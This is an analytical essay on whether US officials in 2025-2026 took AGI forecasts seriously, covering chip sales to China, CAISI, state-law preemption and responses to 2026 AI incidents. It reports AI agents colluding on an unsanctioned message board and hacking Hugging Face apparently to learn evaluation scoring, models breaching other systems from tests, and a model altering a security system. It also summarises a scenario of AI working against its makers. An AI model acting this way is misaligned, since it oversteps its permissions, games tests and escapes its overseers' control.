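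Officials replied that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Defending the H20 in July 2025, Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Software written for Nvidia's chips takes time and money to move to another company's chips. If Nvidia leaves, Chinese developers have to switch, and their payments help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers improve. Huang made a commercial version of the argument in April 2026, when he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

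The argument is reasonable, and Beijing seems to have believed it. China restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though its companies were short of computing power. But the argument is much stronger for a slow contest than for a rapid takeoff. A Chinese laboratory can train models on an H200 as soon as it arrives, while the benefit to America builds up over years as Chinese chipmakers fail to find customers. An official who expected AGI in 2028 and allowed the sales would be giving China computing power before then in exchange for an advantage that would mostly come afterward.

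Lutnick also defended the H20 by saying that China was getting only America's fourth-best chip. Five months later, Trump approved one from the generation just behind the best. Officials weighing the benefit of making China dependent on American chips against the danger of selling them might have moved one step at a time and checked whether the H20 had created any dependence. There was little sign that it had, because China had discouraged its companies from buying it.

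America could later cut off China's supply of new chips, spare parts and software updates, so someone who expected AI to be decisive could still defend the sales. But chips already delivered would keep working, and 75,000 of them are enough to train a large model.

### Updating on the chip sales

The four readings of the record can be compared by asking how likely Trump's government would have been to approve the H200 under each. Suppose that all four start with a probability of 25% and that exactly one is true, which is a simplification because they can apply to different officials. All the probabilities of approval below are invented:

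- 0.15 if officials understood the stakes and kept quiet. They would usually want to deny China the chips, but might value a trade deal more.
- 0.60 if they never examined the forecasts, or rejected them. The chips would be a valuable export with some military uses.
- 0.05 if they accept the danger in order to stay ahead of China. They would be helping the rival they feared.
- 0.50 if factions and interests decide. The answer would depend on who reached Trump.

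The four readings start with equal probabilities, so the new probability of each is its number divided by the sum of all four numbers, 1.30. For example, the reading that officials never examined or rejected the forecasts gets 0.60 ÷ 1.30, or about 46%.

The number most open to dispute is the 0.05. An official who wanted above all to beat China, and who sincerely believed that sales would cripple China's chipmakers, might well approve them. If we raise that probability to 0.40 and leave the rest alone, the sum becomes 1.65:

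| Reading | Start | After the approval | After the approval, if dependence persuades racers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood and kept quiet | 25% | 12% | 9% |
| Never examined the forecasts, or rejected them | 25% | 46% | 36% |
| Accept the danger to beat China | 25% | 4% | 24% |
| Factions and interests | 25% | 38% | 30% |

Under the first set of numbers, the approval nearly rules out the idea that officials were knowingly racing, but under the second it barely affects that idea. People who disagree about what the sales show therefore mostly disagree about whether an intelligent person who expected decisive AI could believe the dependence argument. I think most readers would concede that such a person could believe it if they expected AGI in the late 2030s, but it is much harder to see how they could if they expected AGI before 2029.

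The November 2026 rule supports the factional reading instead. If the probability of issuing it was 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, in the order of the table, then updating the first set of results raises the factional reading to 46%, lowers disbelief to 33%, raises quiet understanding slightly to 14%, and puts racing at only 7%. The factional reading is now the most probable because it makes both decisions fairly likely. Someone who firmly believed that chips were decisive would have been unlikely to make the first decision, and someone who thought they weren't would have had less reason to make the second.

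### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. The institute developed tests and guidance. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release, but it had no power to block a release.

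The US AI Safety Institute's position weakened as soon as Trump returned. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and Reuters reported that none of its staff would join Vance's delegation to the Paris summit. On 3 June, Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

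| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance the science of AI safety, including risks to public safety and rights | Help companies test and secure their systems |
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks and, from October 2024, autonomous malicious behaviour | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Chinese models | A minor subject | A main subject, including hidden backdoors and censorship |
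| Role abroad | Build a network of similar institutes | Resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies |
| Power over releases | None | None |
| Funding from Congress | Up to $10 million for 2024 | A similar sum for 2026 |

The word "demonstrable" matters more than the new name. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack, but nobody can demonstrate that a future model will escape control before one does. An office that addresses only demonstrable risks will therefore tend to address loss of control late. Lutnick's announcement of CAISI's duties didn't mention that risk.

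The US government's treatment of Chinese models fits a contest over market share. In autumn 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That comparison is useful to a foreign government choosing between suppliers.

Lutnick could have closed the institute, since it existed by executive decision and had few defenders in his party. He kept its agreements with the companies and most of its technical work, and a month later the AI Action Plan gave CAISI more to do. This is modest evidence that some officials found dangerous capabilities plausible, because an administration certain that the forecasts were wrong would have had little reason to keep the institute or expand its work. CAISI's testers were available when Anthropic, Google and others submitted models for review in 2026.

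Spending is a better guide to priorities than the testing bodies' mandates, and by that measure the two administrations look similar. Neither the AI Safety Institute nor its successor, CAISI, regularly published its headcount, but both began with dozens of employees. Britain, whose economy is about an eighth the size of America's, initially gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its own safety institute. If the 25% tariff applied to the full price of the chips that Nvidia sold to China in a single quarter of 2026, the US government collected about $600 million, roughly sixty times what Congress gave CAISI for the year.

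Klein's objection that the government's actions were too small for its supposed beliefs is most persuasive here. Biden's officials can answer that Congress sets budgets and that they asked for more, but $10 million is so little by federal standards that a White House that expected AGI within three years could have made the increase a condition of a larger bargain.

### The campaign against state AI laws

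In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as a short passage in an enormous tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later admitted she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. The vote therefore can't show that a majority had considered AGI, or even AI.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, so states could keep their laws if they gave up some funding. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

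The lopsided vote exaggerates the Senate's opposition to the industry. Cruz himself was among the 99, since supporters had nothing to gain by voting for a measure that was going to fail once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed. The senators who really opposed the moratorium had many different reasons, such as children's safety, artists' rights and the powers of the states. Its defeat shows that Congress was unwilling to forbid regulation without offering anything in its place, but it shows very little about how many senators feared superintelligence.

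Trump tried again to block state AI laws by executive order on 11 December 2025, after Congress declined to put the idea into that year's defence bill. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over these laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. He exempted child safety laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the order relied mainly on the threat of lawsuits and lost funding.

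The state laws addressed different risks. The order singled out Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by algorithms. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risks. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, written by Alex Bores, later in the same month that Trump issued his order. An official who wanted to prevent fifty different sets of rules on hiring software but feared losing control of AI could have exempted laws like these, just as Trump exempted child safety laws.

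In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a national law overriding many state AI laws, and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. By the start of December Congress had passed neither such a law nor the three-year override that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June. States could still enforce their laws unless a court stopped them.

Overriding state AI laws is compatible with expecting AGI. Dean Ball expected AGI and has long favoured federal preemption, and a national government might reasonably want to control a technology with military importance. But someone who expected catastrophe would have wanted national safety rules before the override or alongside it. The administration pursued the override for more than a year while most of its own arrangements for frontier models remained voluntary.

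Trump persisted with the campaign even though several Republican governors and populists in his own movement objected, which is evidence that he strongly wanted to reduce regulation. People might want that because they dismiss the dangers, put the race with China first, or are doing what the industry asked, and the campaign is little evidence for any one of these over the others.

### Data centres, energy and the Genesis Mission

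Biden and Trump both helped companies build data centres. In his last week in office, Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for very large ones and aimed to have them running at full capacity by the end of 2027. On his second day in office, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion of private money in AI infrastructure. He replaced Biden's order in July 2025 with one that speeds up permits for projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and his Energy Department offered sites at Oak Ridge, Savannah River and elsewhere.

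Target dates can be better evidence than totals of what policymakers expected from AI. Biden's 2027 target is consistent with expecting the next few years to be decisive, although he again left the work to his successor. In May 2025, Trump set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear power by 2050. New reactors take about a decade to build, so they would supply no power for an AI takeoff in 2027 or 2028. His administration also used emergency powers to keep old coal plants open, which does provide power immediately, but Trump has promoted coal since his first campaign and would probably have done this without AI.

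The Genesis Mission is the most ambitious of these programmes on paper. Trump's order of 24 November 2025 directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, on which AI would propose hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition".

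Trump's order compared its mission to the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.4% of the country's economic output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion a year. The order contained no new money, and the first investments that the Energy Department announced for the mission, in December 2025, came to about $320 million. The Manhattan Project's share is nearly 400 times that amount, and would still be about 40 times the department's spending if that later grew tenfold.

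The gap doesn't prove that Trump expected little from AI. In 1942 no company was going to build an atomic bomb by itself, whereas in 2025 private investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. A president who expected AGI could sensibly remove obstacles and let them pay for it. Trump may have ignored the Special Competitive Studies Project's proposal for a government AGI cluster because companies were already building larger ones.

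But investors pay for things that they can sell. They have much less reason to protect model weights from foreign intelligence services than a government that thinks those weights could decide a war. They also have much less reason to prepare cities for engineered diseases or to fund research on controlling systems that nobody has built yet. Public spending on this work would reveal a belief in AGI, because the market for ordinary AI won't supply enough of it. The Action Plan recommended some of this work in July 2025, but the large sums and presidential ceremonies went to land, power and permits, which a government would also provide for steel or cars if it thought the industry was big enough.

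## Whether dangerous models and incidents changed official behaviour

Before 2026, officials who doubted the warnings about AI could reasonably ask for an example of a dangerous model. By the end of summer 2026, there were several. In April, Anthropic withheld a model because it was so good at hacking. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In September, a researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of rival companies called for a slower pace. If officials had been calm only because they lacked evidence, these events should have changed what they did.

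Policy might have changed a little even without new evidence, because David Sacks gave up the job of AI czar on 26 March, shortly before Anthropic's announcement, and the midterm elections were approaching. But the events revealed different dangers, so we can check whether officials responded to each one or only to those they already took seriously.

### Mythos and the voluntary reviews

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers could exploit them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in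 practice.

The evidence was therefore strong but narrow, since an official could accept all of it and still think AGI was decades away. Anthropic also made the main sacrifice itself by withholding a product it could have sold, a step no federal official had the power to order.

Inside the government, Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross pushed for stronger oversight, and Krishnan helped broker the early-access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI. When Mythos appeared, the Commerce Department already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and voluntary reviews had existed for nearly two years. After Mythos, the reviews covered more companies and had the president's backing. By October the department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

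Trump gave that backing in his order of 2 June, which asked for assessments of up to 30 days before release. The order covers only models designated for their skill at cyber operations, so it would exclude a model that was good at deceiving its operators but bad at hacking. Biden's 2023 order had covered both abilities. Mythos therefore led Trump's officials to rebuild part of the system he had abolished, but without the obligation to report or the clause on evading human control.

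On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public. Anthropic added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If the government used its full 30 days to assess Fable 5, it must have started by 10 May, before Trump signed the order.

A review without a veto can still be useful. Thirty days' warning gives agencies time to repair their own systems, and a company that ignored a serious finding would look reckless if something went wrong. But a company has the most reason to skip the review when its model is alarming and a rival is unwilling to wait.

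### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

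Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack, unlike Mythos, was evidence about control as well as hacking. It also bears on Sacks's August 2025 argument that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. The agents chose a harmful way of pursuing their task, and hundreds of them cooperated. Sacks could still say he was right about final goals, because people had given the agents the overall task.

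Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test, and Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the hacking began. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called this series of incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

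The federal response was slow. Trump turned down the proposed industry-funded regulator, and he and the companies signed their voluntary accord about ten weeks after the break-in. California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). California's Democratic leaders had political reasons to challenge a company close to Trump, and a court may reject their case. Still, the lawsuit suggests that existing law gave governments some options beyond asking for promises.

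### The resignations and the call to slow down

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and wrote that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). He told the BBC that people inside the companies were sincerely afraid of what the next two years would bring. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

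On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that people could lose control of AI and that companies should develop it more slowly. ifeng's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026) lists his proposals: independent oversight of how companies develop models, regulation of the whole industry, and an international agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Altman wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and feared that one person or company might use very powerful AI to impose its views on everybody else.

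Trump rejected the warnings at once. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were hyping things that would never happen, according to ifeng, citing the Washington Post. The next day he called the concern a hoax and a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*.

Officials had some reason to give these warnings less weight than they gave Mythos, because testers can check whether a model breaks into a computer but not whether an executive is sincere. A leading company may also want everyone to slow down so that it keeps its lead. That suspicion is weaker when three rivals agree, because a freeze that protects the leader hurts the others. Musk's support meant less than it appeared to, since at about the same time he was among the executives advising Trump against the proposed regulator.

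Amodei's essay also reflected more than his own opinion, since two months earlier, hundreds of agents had escaped the limits their developer set. That September, Trump responded to the people giving the warnings but did not explain what had happened in July.

### What the companies promised on 29 September

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The text fills one page, with a second page for signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of controls and auditing:

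| Who does the checking | What they do |
|---|---|
| The teams running the controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that it doesn't hack into systems |
| A separate internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
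| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text allows for the measures to become "laws or regulations" one day, but it creates no legal duty.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, and the design makes sense for the July incident. If OpenAI's executives did ignore warnings from their own staff, a board committee that heard from those staff directly might have intervened. But financial audits work partly because the law requires them, accountants have agreed on standards, and investors can sue an auditor who misses a fraud. Nobody has comparable standards for deciding whether a model is aligned, so a company could hire a sympathetic evaluator and pass a weak test without breaking the accord.

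Kupor's argument about securities law offers a partial answer, since directors who hide an alarming report from shareholders can face lawsuits. That pressure is greatest on listed companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its leaked prospectus already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI had postponed its share sale, so it had fewer disclosure duties than its listed rivals. The law also protects investors rather than the public, and their interests can differ.

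Of Amodei's proposals, the accord partly adopts independent oversight, leaves industry-wide regulation for later, and omits an international agreement. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The two men disagreed about whether the government should add anything to the accord's promises.

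Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also compared it to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. It also reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. Some of the president's largest backers were therefore people the government might have regulated, though the donation doesn't show that Brockman bought a weak agreement.

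The accord had a precedent in July 2023, when seven companies promised the Biden White House, among other things, to test their models internally and externally before release. Biden added compulsory reporting about three months later. Trump's accord is more specific about who must check what, and it mentions alignment, which his June order did not. But it came three years after the companies' promises, when models had already attacked other organisations, and it returned companies to roughly the level of obligation they had in July 2023.

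### The task force and its 120 days

Five days later Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton chairs it and leads it with Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Sacks is also a member. Fortune reported that the force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

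The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The model did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, so the warning is some evidence that officials had begun to care about models acting without permission even when nobody was hurt.

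At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and divided up the work, as Stan reported:

- Michael will build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.
- Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord.
- The science advisers' report on AI risk will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and biosecurity and dual-use applications, as well as model control.

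According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, participants in the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The leaders therefore threatened companies without saying what the penalty would be. Ferguson may be able to impose one, because the FTC can act against businesses that deceive the public, and these might include a company that advertised its audits and then failed to carry them out. That would give the accord some legal force, though only against companies that had signed it or made similar promises.

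An incident reporting system would also fix the government's reliance, until now, on companies choosing to disclose many of their failures. But Michael, who has to build the system, is reportedly wary of anything that slows development. The science advisers who write the risk report may be the president's advisory council, which Sacks and Michael Kratsios co-chair. If so, Sacks would help oversee a study of loss of control after spending more than a year telling people that they worried about it too much.

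Ruberry reports that the task force must complete its own report on AI's risks and opportunities, and on the federal government's responsibilities, within 120 days of the charter's adoption, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027. Officials need very little belief in a danger to commission a study, so their response to any danger described in the report will be much better evidence of what they believe.

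### Vance from spring to winter

JD Vance spoke about AI both before and after the main events of 2026, so we can compare his statements. In May he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". By the start of September he had a different concern, telling a Christian podcaster that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, according to Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*. His example was a burial ceremony held for a retired model. He also called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Lotz contrasted these remarks with the administration's support for deregulation. The September remarks show that Vance dislikes some of the culture around AI, but they include no forecast of what AI will be able to do.

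Vance was suspicious when Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for a slower pace. He said in September 2026 that it felt "weird" that so many companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that it reminded him of "a bit of a Trojan horse". He had made nearly the same argument in Paris in February 2025. The evidence had changed a great deal since then, which suggests he was applying an old view of the industry rather than drawing a new conclusion. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that he still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules that would address the risks and keep America ahead of China.

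Vance seemed more alarmed a few days later. CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) put his warning about a "Frankenstein" alongside reports of AI programs behaving unexpectedly. The comparison suggests he thought people could lose control of AI, as Frankenstein lost control of his creation. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) was unconvinced and called it a "half-skeptical act" for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

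At the end of the month Vance again offered reassurance, dismissing the fear that AI would become Skynet, the system in the *Terminator* films that seizes nuclear weapons and sends out killer robots. But he warned that frontier models already posed significant cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). The two September comparisons are compatible if he believes that AI can misbehave badly but can't take over. Skynet is also an easy scenario to dismiss, and someone who dismisses it can still fear that companies will hand important decisions to systems they don't understand.

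### The Samford speech

On 1 December, Vance spoke at Samford University in Alabama. PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) reported that his party had just suffered a historic defeat and that he was considering a run for president. Most of the speech was about the economy. He said he expected AI to create enormous prosperity, but that it could also produce extreme inequality. The robots would not steal every job, he said, but they could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country", a phrase that Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama* takes from USA Today and Geo News.

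This was a change from Paris, where Vance had presented AI almost entirely as good for workers. But it did not bring him closer to expecting AGI, because a wage slave still has a job. If AI could do nearly all intellectual work for less than a person costs, many workers would lose their jobs, and Vance continued to deny that this would happen.

The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026) that he also said people must control the robots and not the other way round. He was explaining why it matters whose interests regulation serves, so he seems to have meant that workers should not be at the mercy of machines and their owners, rather than that humans might lose control of AI.

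The only AI law Vance asked Congress for in the speech concerned free speech. He said that the creators of nearly every powerful model were "extremely secular" and "extremely progressive", and he predicted terrible censorship under the next Democratic president unless Congress acted. As an example, he claimed that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen notes that the outlets gave no further detail. If it happened as he described, a model had changed a security system to follow its own priorities, perhaps against the owner's wishes. People worried about control of AI would find that at least as troubling as the politics, but Vance treated it as an example of the makers' ideology.

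| Danger | Vance's position |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Accepts it as a present risk |
| Surveillance | Accepts it when authoritarian states use AI for this, as he said in Paris |
| Inequality | Accepts it, and wants regulation that serves workers |
| Political bias and censorship | Accepts it, and wants a law |
| Machines deciding whom to kill | Wants people to make these decisions |
| AI replacing nearly all workers | Rejects it |
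| AI escaping control and seizing power | Rejects it in its most extreme form; was less clear about milder ones |

Most of the dangers he accepts as real have a human culprit, such as a hacker, a foreign government or a greedy employer. His demand for a free speech law shows that he does not object to binding AI rules in general. He wants one for a danger he believes in, so his caution about rules for other dangers probably means he considers those dangers less serious.

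Vance had a motive to say popular things. Spiering (2026), in *Vance Fires the First Shot in the War for the ’28 Nomination*, thought that the speech ended rumours that he might not run in 2028, and reported that Trump praised it. But it annoyed some conservatives. Rothman (2026), in *JD Vance Adopts Democratic Rhetoric on Wealth Inequality*, complained that Vance had adopted a left-wing cause, but noted that he had long supported a higher minimum wage and action against big business. Vance was therefore probably sincere about inequality, but the speech is weak evidence that the events of 2026 changed his mind, since he was fitting AI into a view of the economy that he already held.

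### Whether the evidence moved policy

There is a fairly strong case that dangerous models and incidents changed official behaviour. In January 2025 Trump abolished compulsory reporting for the most powerful models, and for more than a year his officials spoke of oversight mainly as an obstacle. Between June and October 2026 he signed an order encouraging early government access to new models, got six companies to promise audits and created a task force that seeks reports of incidents. His donors and his rivalry with China had changed much less than the models had, so they are less likely to explain the shift. Sacks's departure as AI czar may have contributed, but he remained influential enough to weaken the June order, so it can't explain the whole change.

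The less flattering conclusion is that evidence moved policy only on cybersecurity, and only as far as voluntary measures:

| Measure | Dangers that it covers | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks and AI that evades human control | Report training plans and safety tests |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Models chosen for their cyber abilities | Nothing; they may offer early access |
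| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, alignment, and models that hack by themselves | Nothing; six companies made promises |
| Task force, October 2026 | Incidents of many kinds, and a study that includes model control | Unclear; its leaders demand prompt reports but discussed no new rules |

The right-hand column fully supports this conclusion, but the middle one does not quite. After Mythos, officials wrote about hacking. After the break-in at Hugging Face, alignment and "model control" appeared in documents that Trump signed or his task force approved. The evidence about control therefore had some effect, even though the president was calling the danger a hoax in the same month. Staff and companies may have supplied the language about alignment and control without changing his mind.

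An official could have considered the July incident honestly and still not worried about catastrophe. Suppose the incident was three times as likely if advanced AI is very hard to control as if it isn't. Someone who had thought there was a 30% chance that it is very hard to control should have raised that estimate to 56%, but someone who had started at 1% should have gone up only to about 3%. So the weak response doesn't prove that officials ignored the evidence, but it does count against the idea that they had simply been waiting for evidence, because undecided people would have changed their estimates much more.

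By the start of December the administration had asked companies to report promptly any incident in which a model attacks somebody, but had not required them to. A requirement would barely slow development, and the government would learn about dangers that even Vance accepts. The administration's failure to impose one counts against the idea that officials objected to acting only because doing so would slow development.

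## How the record compares with the governments in AI scenarios

Two widely read forecasts of AGI also predict how the US government will respond to it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The forecasters took AGI as seriously as anyone, but in both forecasts officials do not yet grasp the stakes in 2025. The government responds late and then takes a large part in running the AI companies.

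### Aschenbrenner's national project

In *IV. The Project*, the chapter of Situational Awareness on government, Aschenbrenner wrote that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, an intelligence explosion (a rapid takeoff) to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

He expected "genuinely terrifying demonstrations of AI" to change officials' minds, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. He thought the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American laboratories might also persuade them. He predicted that scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close, and that people at the Pentagon and in private congressional briefings would ask whether the country needed a new Manhattan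 Project.

Aschenbrenner said little about what officials would know before then. He left open whether the government would understand a couple of years before the intelligence explosion or only in the middle of it.

Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the plan as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That is stronger than Aschenbrenner's prediction. He thought the government might literally nationalise the laboratories, but that they would more likely merge, more or less voluntarily, and then work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

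### What officials know in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is more specific about who knows what. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose successive models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, do more and more of its research.

| Date in the story | What officials know | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI is useful for cyber operations and data analysis | The Pentagon quietly gives OpenBrain more contracts, though its own bureaucracy slows them |
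| January 2027 | A few dozen officials know what Agent-2 can do, while the public does not | Nothing yet |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the AI Safety Institute, and China then steals it | The president decides against nationalisation for now, tightens security and orders cyberattacks on the leading Chinese laboratory |
| May 2027 | The president and his advisers have seen an early Agent-3 and agree that AGI is probably imminent | They require security clearances for people who work on OpenBrain's models |
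| August 2027 | AI is plainly doing most of the work of AI research | They tighten chip controls, wiretap OpenBrain's employees and plan for a rogue AI |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo warns that Agent-4 may be working against its makers | They join a committee that manages OpenBrain |

As late as May 2027, most government employees in *AI 2027* still underestimate how fast AI is improving. The president's circle knows far more than it tells the public, but only from the start of that year. The scenario predicts that senior officials will come to believe in AGI after 2025, say little about it, and continue AI development because China is only two months behind. It therefore doesn't support the idea that they secretly understood everything in 2025.

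At the end, the new committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The committee includes company leaders and government officials, particularly the president, as a co-author explained on Lawfare. If the researchers make the AI obedient, these few people control it.

### The assumptions and the record

| Assumption | In the scenarios | Record by early December 2026 | Result |
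|---|---|---|---|
| When officials become alarmed | 2026 or 2027 for Aschenbrenner; February to August 2027 in *AI 2027* | Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross wanted more oversight after Mythos; Trump called the danger a hoax | Not yet testable, because the dates run through 2027 |
| What alarms them | Hacking, biological weapons, Chinese spying | Mythos, a model that was very good at hacking | Matched, because a hacking model prompted the first change in policy |
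| Secrecy | A few dozen officials know of a model that the public doesn't | Anthropic withheld Mythos but announced it publicly | Not yet testable, because the secrecy starts in January 2027 and outsiders might not detect it |
| Security at the laboratories | Too weak to keep out Chinese spies, who steal a model in February 2027 | Laboratories' own security experts think China has probably penetrated them | Matched on weakness; not yet testable on the theft |
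| Government control of the companies | Joint management by October 2027, or a merged national project by 2027 or 2028 | Voluntary reviews, a voluntary accord and a temporary task force | Not yet testable, because the deadlines haven't passed |
| Treatment of China | Chip controls keep China short of computing power in 2026 and tighten in 2027 | The government approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for companies with Chinese ties, then restricted remote access | Contradicted, because officials loosened the main control |
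| Public opinion | AI is unpopular, and the government presses on | Most Americans thought slowing AI would be good, and Trump ruled it out | Matched, because public worry did not change the main policy |

The match on hacking is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who doubt that AGI is near would have predicted it too. The Pentagon in *AI 2027* is excited about attacking other countries' computers, whereas the officials who responded to Mythos mostly wanted to protect American ones.

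The evidence on security comes largely from people who already expected it to be weak. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major laboratories had told him "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already". He and his co-authors repeated the warning in November 2026, writing that if an American company soon built an AI researcher better than any human, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself.

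In *AI 2027*, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove in July 2027. Government officials in the scenario offer job training and unemployment insurance but otherwise continue as before. Neither scenario gives elections much power over AI policy, and so far the midterms haven't shown this to be wrong.

The record on China counts most against both forecasts, because in each of them fear of China pushes the government closer to the AI companies. In mid-2026 the fictional China relies on smuggled, old and domestically made chips and has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. By then the real Commerce Department had approved large chip sales to China, and Beijing was the main obstacle to them. The remote-access rule of November 2026 fits the scenarios better, and if Bessent's camp keeps winning, policy towards China could still come to resemble them.

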